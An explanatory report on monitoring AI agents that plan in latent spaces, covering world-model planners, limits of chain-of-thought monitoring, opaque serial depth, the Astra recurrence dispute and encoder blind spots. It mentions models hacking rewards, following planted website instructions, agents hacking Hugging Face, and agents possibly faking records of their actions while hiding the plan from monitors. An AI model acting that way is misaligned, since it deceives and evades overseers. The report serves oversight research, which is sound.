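# Overseeing AI agents that plan in learned latent spaces

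## How an agent plans in a latent space, and what written reasoning gave its overseers

A latent planner is an AI agent that chooses actions by predicting their consequences as changes in a learned list of numbers, rather than in words. Researchers have built such agents to move robot arms, make simulated bodies walk, and play board games and video games. One neural network compresses the camera input into this list, called the latent state. Another predicts how the list would change under each course of action the agent considers. The agent then takes the course of action with the best predicted result.

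People who oversee AI agents want to know what an agent is about to do, and why, early enough to stop it. Agents built on large language models have helped with this by writing text as they work towards an answer (their chain of thought), which a person or another model can read. A latent planner leaves no such text, but it does leave many numbers, and it consists of separate parts with distinct jobs. Overseers can therefore ask what they can test, constrain, monitor or translate in each part. Control engineers have asked similar questions about simpler predictive controllers for decades.

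### The planning loop

The agent plans with two learned functions. The encoder $E$ turns an observation $o$, such as a camera frame, into a latent state $z = E(o)$. The dynamics model $f$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, $z' = f(z, a)$. Together they form a world model, to which designers often add a predictor of reward or cost. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train both functions at once on unlabelled recordings of frames and actions. They penalise the gap between the latent state that $f$ predicts and the one that $E$ computes from the real next frame. With this penalty alone, the encoder could give every frame the same latent state, making prediction perfect but useless, so they add a term that keeps the latent states spread out.

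At each decision the agent goes through five steps.

1. It encodes the current observation, $z_0 = E(o)$.
2. It proposes candidate action sequences, each $H$ actions long ($H$ is the planning horizon).
3. It rolls each candidate forward, $z_1 = f(z_0, a_0)$, then $z_2 = f(z_1, a_1)$ and so on, with each prediction serving as input to the next. The resulting sequence of latent states is a rollout.
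4. It scores each rollout with a cost function $c$, where lower is better.
5. It executes the first action of the best candidate, or the first few, takes a new observation and starts again.

A common score is the sum over the rollout,

$$J = c(z_1) + c(z_2) + \dots + c(z_H).$$

The planning algorithm in *VJEPA* (2026) adds up costs in this way, and its cost function can also penalize actions. Some planners score only the final state, by its distance from the latent state of a goal image. Others predict rewards and look for the highest total, which is equivalent to minimizing total cost if each reward is treated as a negative cost.

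Step 5 makes this a case of model predictive control (MPC), a method from control engineering in which a controller plans over a short horizon, acts briefly and plans again. The agent replans because each prediction in a rollout builds on earlier ones, so errors accumulate along the horizon. Maes and colleagues give this as their reason for executing only the first few actions before observing again. People reading the logs therefore can't assume that the agent will carry out the later actions in a plan, since the next cycle may replace them.

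Step 2 is difficult because a robot's actions are continuous, so no computer can try every sequence of them. Several planners use the cross-entropy method, a kind of guided guessing. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agent PlaNet uses it. The search starts with a bell curve centred on zero for each action in a 12-step plan. It draws 1,000 action sequences from these curves, rolls each one out and scores it. It then keeps the best 100, moves the centre of each curve to their average and sets its width to match their spread. After ten rounds, the agent executes the action at the centre of the first curve. When the next observation arrives, the search resets the curves to their starting values so that it does not get stuck near its last answer.

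### A cart and a wall

In an invented example, a cart is 10 metres from a wall and rolling towards it at 4 metres per second. Its operator wants it to stop on a mark 2 metres short of the wall, and above all not to hit the wall. Each step lasts one second. An action $a$ is a change of speed in metres per second, and the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 2 metres per second in one step.

The encoder turns the camera picture into two numbers, $z = (x, y)$. Training gave it no reason to keep distance and speed apart, and here it has mixed them: $x$ is distance plus speed, divided by 10, and $y$ is distance minus speed, divided by 10. The cart starts at $z_0 = (1.4, 0.6)$. A picture of the cart standing on the mark encodes to the goal, $z_g = (0.2, 0.2)$. The dynamics model has learned

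$$f\big((x, y), a\big) = (0.5x + 0.5y,\; -0.5x + 1.5y - 0.2a),$$

which is ordinary motion in an odd coordinate system (the cart changes speed, then rolls for a second at the new speed). The cost of a state is its squared distance from $z_g$. Three candidate plans produce this log:

| Plan | Actions | Predicted latent states | Summed cost $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −2, 0 | (1.0, 0.6), (0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.8) | 2.24 |
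| B | 0, −2, −2 | (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4) | 0.88 |
| C | 0, 0, −2 | (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, −0.2), (0.2, −0.2) | 1.12 |

For plan B the sum is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.88. This is the lowest sum of the three plans, so the cart coasts for one second and plans again.

Someone who knew how the encoder mixes distance and speed could undo the mixing and see how each plan ends. Plan A brakes at once and leaves the cart standing 8 metres from the wall. Plan B coasts for a second, then brakes and stops the cart at 4 metres. Plan C coasts for two seconds and hits the wall at 2 metres per second. The planner has ranked this collision ahead of plan A, the most cautious plan, but nothing in the log shows it, because (0.2, −0.2) looks like any other pair of numbers there. The log also contains no reason for choosing B. The closest thing to one is the number 0.88, whereas a language model driving the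 same cart might have written that there was room to coast for a second. The same is true of the method in general, since *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that the cross-entropy method ranks candidates only by their latent cost.

If the search runs one round of the cross-entropy method on these plans and keeps the best two, B and C, their average is 0, −1, −2. This new plan has a cost of 0.86, lower than any of the three, even though one of the two plans averaged collides. It brings the cart to 2 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second, and one more second of braking would stop it on the mark. The new plan was never among the candidates. PlaNet acts on an average of this kind at the end of its search, so a log of scored candidates might not include a rollout of the plan behind the action. An overseer who wants to see that rollout has to run the model again.

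Real logs are much longer. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot planner from Meta whose latent state has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000. The planner looks one step ahead and tries 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, so choosing a single arm movement requires 8,000 predicted states, or nearly 2.9 billion numbers, and takes 16 seconds of computing. The cost function then reduces each state to one number. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) follows the same loop with a different encoder, and its basic cost is the average squared difference between two grids of 256 × 1,280 numbers. A large difference in a few numbers can therefore produce the same score as a small difference in many.

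### Which systems plan while they act

PlaNet chooses every action by planning at run time. It has no policy network, which would map a state directly to an action. Its decoder, which generates images from latent states, helps in training, but the planner never uses it.

Its successors in the Dreamer line instead train an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how well things will go from a given state (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Both learn from rollouts that the world model generates, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls background planning. After training, Dreamer samples its actions from the actor with no lookahead. The fourth version, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned to obtain diamonds in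 the video game Minecraft using only recordings and its own imagined rollouts, without playing the game during training. The task requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

The difference matters for oversight, because an agent that does not look ahead at run time has no rollouts to log. After training, the 2023 Dreamer stops predicting ahead, but its actor still reads the latent state that the world model's encoder and recurrent part keep up to date. Maes and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that such agents no longer need the world model once training ends. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, that a policy can retain the biases of the imagined experience it learned from, so errors in the world model can affect the agent even after training.

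MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), chooses each move by searching a tree of possible continuations. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and it matched the strength of an earlier program that had the rules of the board games built in. Its latent state is trained only to support predictions of reward, value and the move to play, which makes it a "value-equivalent" model. The state doesn't have to correspond to the position on the board, and according to the paper it has no environmental meaning attached to it.

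*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent that also plans at run time, for 104 simulated control tasks. The agent has an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a predictor of total reward beyond the horizon, and a small policy that suggests some of the candidate plans. Its search resembles the cross-entropy method but weights the better candidates by their scores when it updates its guesses. The search also starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step, whereas PlaNet starts from scratch. The version that *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes has a latent state of 512 numbers, which is small compared with V-JEPA 2's.

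V-JEPA 2 is one of the joint-embedding planners, which learn to predict the encoder's features of the next frame rather than the frame itself. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its dynamics model from under 62 hours of robot recordings. A person gives it a picture of the goal, and at run time it plans actions to bring the predicted features close to those of the picture. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, but grasped a box in only 25%. For the pick-and-place task, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages. The goal, given in pictures, is the only part of the plan that an overseer can simply look at.

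*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these planners so far, with a dynamics model of up to 8 billion parameters and data from 12 kinds of robot. As training compute grows, the model's prediction error falls along a regular curve and its planning succeeds more often. In tasks that involve moving objects, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. Such agents are therefore likely to improve at a rate their builders can forecast.

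### Three kinds of unwritten plan

An explicit latent planner, such as PlaNet or V-JEPA 2, is only one way for an AI system to plan without writing anything down. A language model can do multi-step reasoning in its hidden states, and a network can behave as though it had looked ahead even if it has no component for doing so. In all three cases, the overseer has no written plan to read, but what they can examine instead differs.

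With an explicit planner, the overseer can query each part separately. In the cart example, a picture of the cart standing against the wall encodes to (0, 0), and the cost function gives that state 0.08. A picture of the cart standing 4 metres from the wall encodes to (0.4, 0.4), and the cost is again 0.08. These two queries show that the cost function measures distance from the mark and doesn't account for the wall. The dynamics model is also faulty. Given the last state of plan C, in which the cart is at the wall and still moving, and the action "no change of speed", it predicts (0, −0.4), which puts the cart 2 metres beyond the wall. The model has evidently never learned that walls stop the cart. The overseer can run these tests without having the agent move or explain itself.

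Researchers have also tried architectures that let a language model take more reasoning steps in a continuous latent space before it writes anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The hidden states of such a model follow one another much as the states in a rollout do. But the model need not have one function that predicts the world and another that scores the prediction, so an overseer may have no function that takes an action and returns its predicted outcome.

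Implicit planning is even harder to identify. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search to a single simulation, so that its policy network alone chose the moves, it still played Atari games well. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. A network like this may compute something like a lookahead inside its layers, or it may have learned good responses to familiar situations, and good play alone doesn't show which. It is similarly unclear whether Dreamer's actor looks ahead at run time, although the world model it trained in still exists. An overseer can query that model to see what the actor learned from, but this doesn't reveal what the actor is now computing.

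### What chain-of-thought monitoring provides

Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning text, along with other relevant information, and flags anything that looks suspicious or harmful. The operator can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate further. This has been useful because models that exploited flaws in their reward, manipulated data or followed instructions planted on a website have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". The reasoning text has also helped developers notice when a test was broken or when the model had detected that it was being tested.

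Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might put its bad intentions in writing. The first is that models tend to reason out loud even when they don't need to, though Korbak and colleagues do not regard this tendency as robust. The second, stronger reason is that long reasoning requires writing. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably take long planning, which requires working memory to store and reuse intermediate results. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only through a token the model has written, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must pass through the text. People can by default understand this text because the model learned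 its language from human writing.

The argument has weaknesses, most of which the paper names. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. The text may show the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays in the activations (researchers have begun to measure how much models can already work out without writing). Training that rewards only results may let the wording drift away from plain English, and training that rewards nice-looking reasoning may make it less honest. Monitoring still has some value, because on hard tasks overseers of a transformer language model have some grounds to expect that part of the plan will appear in the text.

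Those grounds don't hold for a latent planner, except for the part about working memory. RoboJEPA's dynamics model is itself a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and to predict several steps ahead it has to output an intermediate result and take it back in as input, much as a language model does with a token. But the intermediate result is a grid of visual features, trained to match what the encoder computes from the next frame, and nothing in the training pushes it towards human language. A harder task requires longer rollouts or a wider search, so the planner computes more vectors, but it still doesn't have to write anything. A planner with no language output also has no habit of explaining itself.

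In a talk on *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers had expected agents like these, deep networks reasoning in high-dimensional vector spaces, which people could supervise only by watching their behavior. That may be about right for implicit planners, but it is too pessimistic for explicit ones, because their intermediate results sit in known places and the overseer can query the functions that produced them. The scores even have one advantage over a chain of thought, because the search used them to choose, whereas a chain of thought can omit what actually influenced the model's choice. An overseer can rely on the fact that the cart coasted because 0.88 is less than 1.12 and 2.24, but has to examine the parts to find out that 1.12 stood for a collision.

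## How much planning already happens outside written text

At the end of 2026, agents that plan entirely in a latent space are still specialized systems that move robot arms or play particular games. The agents that write software, do mathematics and operate computers are language models, which still do much of their reasoning in text but can do more and more of it without writing it down. In September 2026, a news outlet set off a public dispute by reporting that OpenAI had changed its newest model's architecture in a way that increases this ability.

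### Latent planners are still specialists

V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA control robot arms that pick up and move objects. MuZero and the latest Dreamer agent, both built by Google DeepMind, play games. Dreamer's Minecraft task is by far the longest of these tasks, but it is weaker evidence of latent planning because the agent doesn't look ahead while it plays.

Language models can handle a much wider range of tasks than V-JEPA 2 or MuZero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks. These scores don't compare the two kinds of agent on the same task. V-JEPA 2 takes its goal as a picture and MuZero pursues a game score, so neither could attempt a job described in words. If a general-purpose agent starts to plan mostly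 outside text in the next few years, it will probably be a language model whose reasoning has moved into its hidden states.

### How a language model can reason without writing

Where an ordinary transformer goes through its layers once for each token, a looped transformer goes through some of them several times before it writes the next one, a technique that also goes by the name of recurrent depth. A typical design works like this:

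1. The first few layers turn the text so far into hidden states, one list of numbers per token.
2. A middle block of layers takes in these hidden states and puts out new ones of the same size.
3. The same block takes its own output as its next input, usually together with the result of step 1 so that the question doesn't fade, and repeats this several times.
4. The last few layers turn the final hidden state into a choice of next token.

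A looped model uses the same weights in every loop, so 20 layers looped four times do as many steps in sequence as 80 ordinary layers, with a quarter of the weights to store. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this is commercially appealing because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A looped model still writes one token at a time, and with few loops it may not differ much from an ordinary model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* that 60 layers run twice can be about as deep as 120 layers run once.

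Continuous thoughts depart further from written reasoning. When an ordinary model reasons in text, it turns its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and feeds only that back in. COCONUT, a method from Meta, skips this choice and feeds the whole hidden state back in as the next input. Training starts with a model that can solve problems in written steps. It replaces the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. At each stage the training score depends only on the remaining text, so the thoughts can take whatever form helps with the answer.

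The training algorithm also adjusts each thought by working backwards from the answer through all the later thoughts. It can't do this through a written token, because picking a token is an all-or-nothing choice. Redwood Research thinks this kind of adjustment is especially likely to make a model's intermediate states hard to monitor.

### Opaque serial depth

As Korbak and colleagues argued, a transformer can only carry out a long enough chain of reasoning by passing it through its text. How long is long enough depends on the architecture. Three researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to count it: Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so what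 matters is the longest path through the circuit. The depth of a function $f$ is

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths in each. The definition limits the size of the circuit, since otherwise a gigantic table of ready-made answers would make every function look shallow. To get the *opaque* serial depth, the analyst marks the points that a person can read, such as written tokens, and takes the deepest stretch of computation between them.

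Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the sequential steps in a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple function to the result. Each neuron in the second layer takes four: one to multiply its four inputs by four weights in parallel, two to add the products in pairs, and one to apply its function. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so widening a network adds few steps compared with adding layers.

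Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds on its depth. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model, the smallest the paper covers, to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Redwood Research keeps the idea but lets a single step be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lowers the figure for the smallest of those Gemma models to 1,954. It also counts output as readable only if the model learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand, and if the developer has not added new symbols with no human meaning or turned the text into a code for hidden states. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. Redwood Research accepts this flaw because it wants a number that developers can calculate before training begins.

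For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of a hidden state and $T$ the length of the text in tokens. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and room for 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Loops and continuous thoughts multiply the depth of a single pass, as these variants of the same small model show:

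| Design | Passes with nothing readable in between | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with written reasoning | 1 | 1,954 |
| All layers looped four times | 4 | 7,800 |
| 50 continuous thoughts in a row | 50 | 98,000 |

By Redwood Research's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. A very small model with 50 continuous thoughts would be more than five times as deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that depth would have no upper limit in a model that could store hidden states in a lasting memory, read them later and write new ones, because the chain could continue from one task to the next.

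The same count applies to latent planners. PlaNet searches in ten rounds, each 12 steps long and dependent on the one before, so it uses its dynamics model 120 times in sequence, with nothing readable between the camera image it receives and the action it chooses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve planning problems in general. A language model with low opaque depth should therefore struggle to plan much in a single pass. This limit doesn't apply to a latent planner, which is designed to run many steps in sequence.

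Depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a system can do, but not how well it does it. PlaNet, for example, uses its 120 steps only to move simulated bodies. Redwood Research advises companies to report depth only for general-purpose systems.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. The report said the resulting loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might push the technique further.

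Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the episode, reproduces the argument. Greenblatt accepted that the recurrence seemed limited and that Astra would still depend to some extent on written reasoning. Greenblatt mainly feared that a developer would next scale up the loops until the model reasoned almost entirely in latent space. Greenblatt had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. With latent reasoning, the agents could have planned a false record of their actions without leaving any sign of the plan in their text.

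Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023, before models routinely reasoned at length in text. As Hashim notes, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave no further detail when asked. Pachocki's reply reassured some of the alarmed researchers. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the original news very bad if true. He called the clarification great news but urged companies to go no further.

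Pachocki's figure is more reassuring when compared with the usual growth in depth. Redwood Research estimates that ordinary scaling, without loops, multiplies depth by about 1.22 a year, which would double it over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. If Pachocki is right, Astra is no deeper than an ordinary transformer of its generation might have been. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn the comparison into a number. Greenblatt's main fear also still stands, because a company with a working looped model can add loops much faster than 22% a year.

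The depth of hidden computation also depends on whether it is counted for one token or for a whole answer. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache and use them to process later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only results from the same layer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an exception in Huginn, an open looped model. To save memory, Huginn can let later loops overwrite the results of earlier ones. If there are ten loops but the cache holds only five sets of results, the sixth loop overwrites the first. When the next token begins its first loop, it reads results that have already been through six. The chain of hidden computation can then grow with every token, even though no token gets more than ten loops. It isn't public whether Astra's loops share results in this way. A depth "within a factor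 of two" would be much less reassuring if it described one token rather than a whole answer.

People also disagreed about how much the loops contributed to the drop in monitorability that OpenAI acknowledged in Astra. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for the trend in capabilities to explain, and Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without loops would do much to settle the question, but only a developer can do this at Astra's scale.

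### Asking developers to disclose depth

Nine days after the first news report, Redwood Research published a *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It proposes that AI companies report the range of opaque serial depths across their general-purpose models and have a third party verify the report. The report would cover every model at least as capable as the best public one of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. The verifier wouldn't need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough. A company could state its depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, using the same method for both, which would reveal little about its design. Pachocki made this kind of comparison with GPT-4, which is not an open-weight model.

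Redwood Research also wants companies to share evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, and to let outside experts run their own experiments. It wants each company to publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky and what tests would persuade it that one is safe to use.

Depth alone can overstate or understate how much planning happens outside written text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high count because 12,200 of its steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its own definition. Agents that pass parts of their KV caches to each other, however, could communicate in hidden states while adding very little depth, so a company would also need to describe how its agents exchange information. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its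 work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file such a report with the AI Office, which oversees these models.

### What models can do without writing

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured unwritten reasoning by giving models mathematics problems to solve without written working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on results the Institute released in December, Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take the student more than about 6 minutes.

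An earlier version of this test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. The estimate then was about 30 minutes. The Institute had little time for testing, and according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, it warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the test problems in training. If the December figure was inflated in the same way, the true number could be well below 40 minutes, but the figure would have to be more than six times too high to erase the gap. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the Institute's researchers conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

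Greater depth alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold jump in unwritten mathematics, because depth has at most doubled since GPT-4. But a model can also improve by doing more in each step, for instance by recalling a useful theorem that it once had to derive. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports this reading. It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. Base models with lower perplexity, which predict unseen text better, reasoned better without writing.

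Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning, so the study doesn't rule out architecture in general as a cause. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. A developer could hardly avoid this effect by giving up loops, because better prediction is the main aim of pretraining.

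*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) offers contrary evidence. The researchers tested how many steps ahead a model can plan within a single pass, using a star-shaped puzzle with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. The model sees all the connections and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way there from the centre. All branches look alike near the centre, so the model can't beat random guessing without tracing the whole branch. The researchers trained each model on branches of one length only and graded only its answer.

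A small transformer trained from scratch learned to trace three steps without writing them out. GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, both vastly larger, reached five after further training. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not train, reached seven. The standard was generous, since a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. Models that had learned to trace five steps sometimes traced up to eight in later tests, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. When the researchers let a model write out its steps, it learned to trace 20 after only 20 training updates.

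These results are consistent with the Institute's. A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes may need only a few sequential steps if the model knows a lot and can try several approaches at once, whereas the star puzzle allows no such shortcut. The ceiling also applies mainly to what a model can discover for itself when it gets credit only for a complete solution. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. Ordinary training data contain problems of every difficulty, so a large model might get similar help unintentionally. The study therefore gives some grounds for relying on written reasoning when a task needs a long chain of planning that the model hasn't practised, but much weaker grounds when the model has practised it a lot.

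### Will latent reasoning take over?

The Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities for its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). Their disagreements, listed in the summary *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, include whether architectures that reason entirely in hidden states will replace those that reason in text. The Institute warns that if this happens, overseers would lose one of their strongest sources of information. Many of the arguments on each side became public a few months later in the Astra dispute.

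People who expect hidden reasoning to replace written reasoning point to efficiency and competition. In the small Gemma model, a written token is one choice out of 262,144, which carries at most 18 bits. The hidden state behind it has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless, but a model that feeds back only the token discards nearly all of it. If hidden reasoning makes models cheaper or better, a company that avoids it could lose ground to one that uses it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI, having got recurrence to work at all, could now increase it massively.

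One reason to doubt that much planning already happens outside written text is that it is hard to train. A model can learn to reason in text by imitating the enormous amount of reasoning people have written down, but nobody has a collection of hidden states for it to imitate. The star puzzles show how much written steps can help. One researcher in the Astra dispute thought it quite unlikely that the model ran anything like 100 passes per token, because such a model would be hard to train. Developers of open models have so far preferred to lengthen the written reasoning, and Redwood Research finds that those models have not become significantly deeper in recent years.

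Companies also have their own incentives to keep models' reasoning readable. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, since nobody wants a very capable model that could do serious harm undetected. This incentive is weaker than it sounds, because a company that gives up readable reasoning gets the whole gain in performance but bears only part of the risk. An agreement among developers could change that, and several researchers at OpenAI called for one in September. It would be hard to maintain without the kind of disclosure Redwood Research proposes.

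A few people doubt that loops are bad for oversight. One contributor to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, an online discussion, who had studied Huginn, suggested that looping may keep a model's intermediate states closer to words, and so easier to read, than those of an ordinary transformer. This is an intuition from small experiments, and it depends on how well anyone can translate hidden states.

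The training difficulties make a complete switch to latent reasoning within a year or two seem unlikely, though efficiency gives companies a lasting reason to keep trying. Even without a complete switch, overseers could lose much of the information they now get from written reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra's depth is still close to that of a 2023 model, yet it already uses its hidden states to solve problems that its predecessors had to work out in text.

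## The encoder: what the latent state keeps and what it loses

In an explicit latent planner, the encoder is the part to examine first, because the other parts all work from its output. The dynamics model, the cost function, the planner and most of the checks added to the agent never receive the camera image. If the encoder drops the fact that makes a situation dangerous, nothing that reads only the latent state can be relied on to recover it.

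The cart's encoder in the earlier example lost nothing, because its two numbers determine distance and speed. Suppose a smaller encoder keeps only the first number, the sum of distance and speed, divided by 10. A cart 10 metres from the wall moving at 4 metres per second and a cart 5 metres away moving at 9 metres per second both encode to 1.4. The slower cart can stop 8 metres short of the wall, but the faster one hits it within a second, however hard it brakes. A monitor that reads only this number can't distinguish the two carts, so it has to raise the alarm for both or for neither.

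### Fibers

The fiber of a latent state $z$ is the set of all physical situations that end up as $z$:

$$E^{-1}(z) = \{x : E(x) = z\}.$$

Here $x$ is the physical situation, and $E$ covers the sensors and the encoder together. A check that uses only the latent state $z$ and a proposed action $a$ is some function $r(z, a)$. If $x$ and $x'$ lie on the same fiber, then $E(x) = E(x')$, so $r(E(x), a) = r(E(x'), a)$ for any $r$. If the action is safe in $x$ and disastrous in $x'$, the check must be wrong about one of them. A bigger classifier or more training data doesn't change this.

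Most of what an encoder discards is harmless, and a good encoder should discard details such as the colour of the wall. The loss matters when some situations with the same latent state are safe and others are not. A monitor with memory can often help, since two situations that share a latent state now may have different ones a moment later, though in some systems they never do.

### A failure that leaves no trace

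Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct such a system from two variables. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so $z = x_1$. If $x_1$ starts at zero and the controller, which reads only $z$, does nothing, the system comes down to

$$\dot{x}_1 = u = 0, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - x_2.$$

A dot means rate of change, $u$ is the action, $k$ is a positive growth rate, and $h$ is the true safety margin, which is negative when the system is unsafe.

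Let $k$ be 0.1, and compare two copies of the system. In one, the hidden variable starts at exactly 0 and stays there, so the margin is 1 forever. In the other it starts at 0.01, and the margin at time $t$ is $1 - 0.01e^{0.1t}$. This reaches zero when $e^{0.1t} = 100$, at $t = \ln(100)/0.1 \approx 46$. The second copy produces this record:

| Time | Latent state | Action | Residual | Hidden variable | True margin |
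|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.03 | −3.03 |

An overseer who logs the agent's internals gets only the latent state, the action and the residual (the gap between what the dynamics model predicted and what then happened). The residual is zero because the model is exactly right about everything it represents. The safe copy produces an identical log, with zeros in all three columns, so no monitor can use the log to tell the two copies apart, even if it remembers the whole history.

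The same comparison rules out a certificate, which Mootz and colleagues define as a function $\phi$ of the latent state that never exceeds the true margin in any situation the system can reach, so that a positive $\phi$ guarantees safety. At $z = 0$, $\phi$ has a single value, and no number is low enough to stay below a margin that falls without limit. Yet $1 - z$, an obvious candidate, stays at 1 as the margin falls and passes the standard mathematical test for keeping the latent model safe.

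The proof needs the hidden variable to have three properties:

- it never affects the latent state;
- it grows on its own;
- the true margin falls without limit as it grows.

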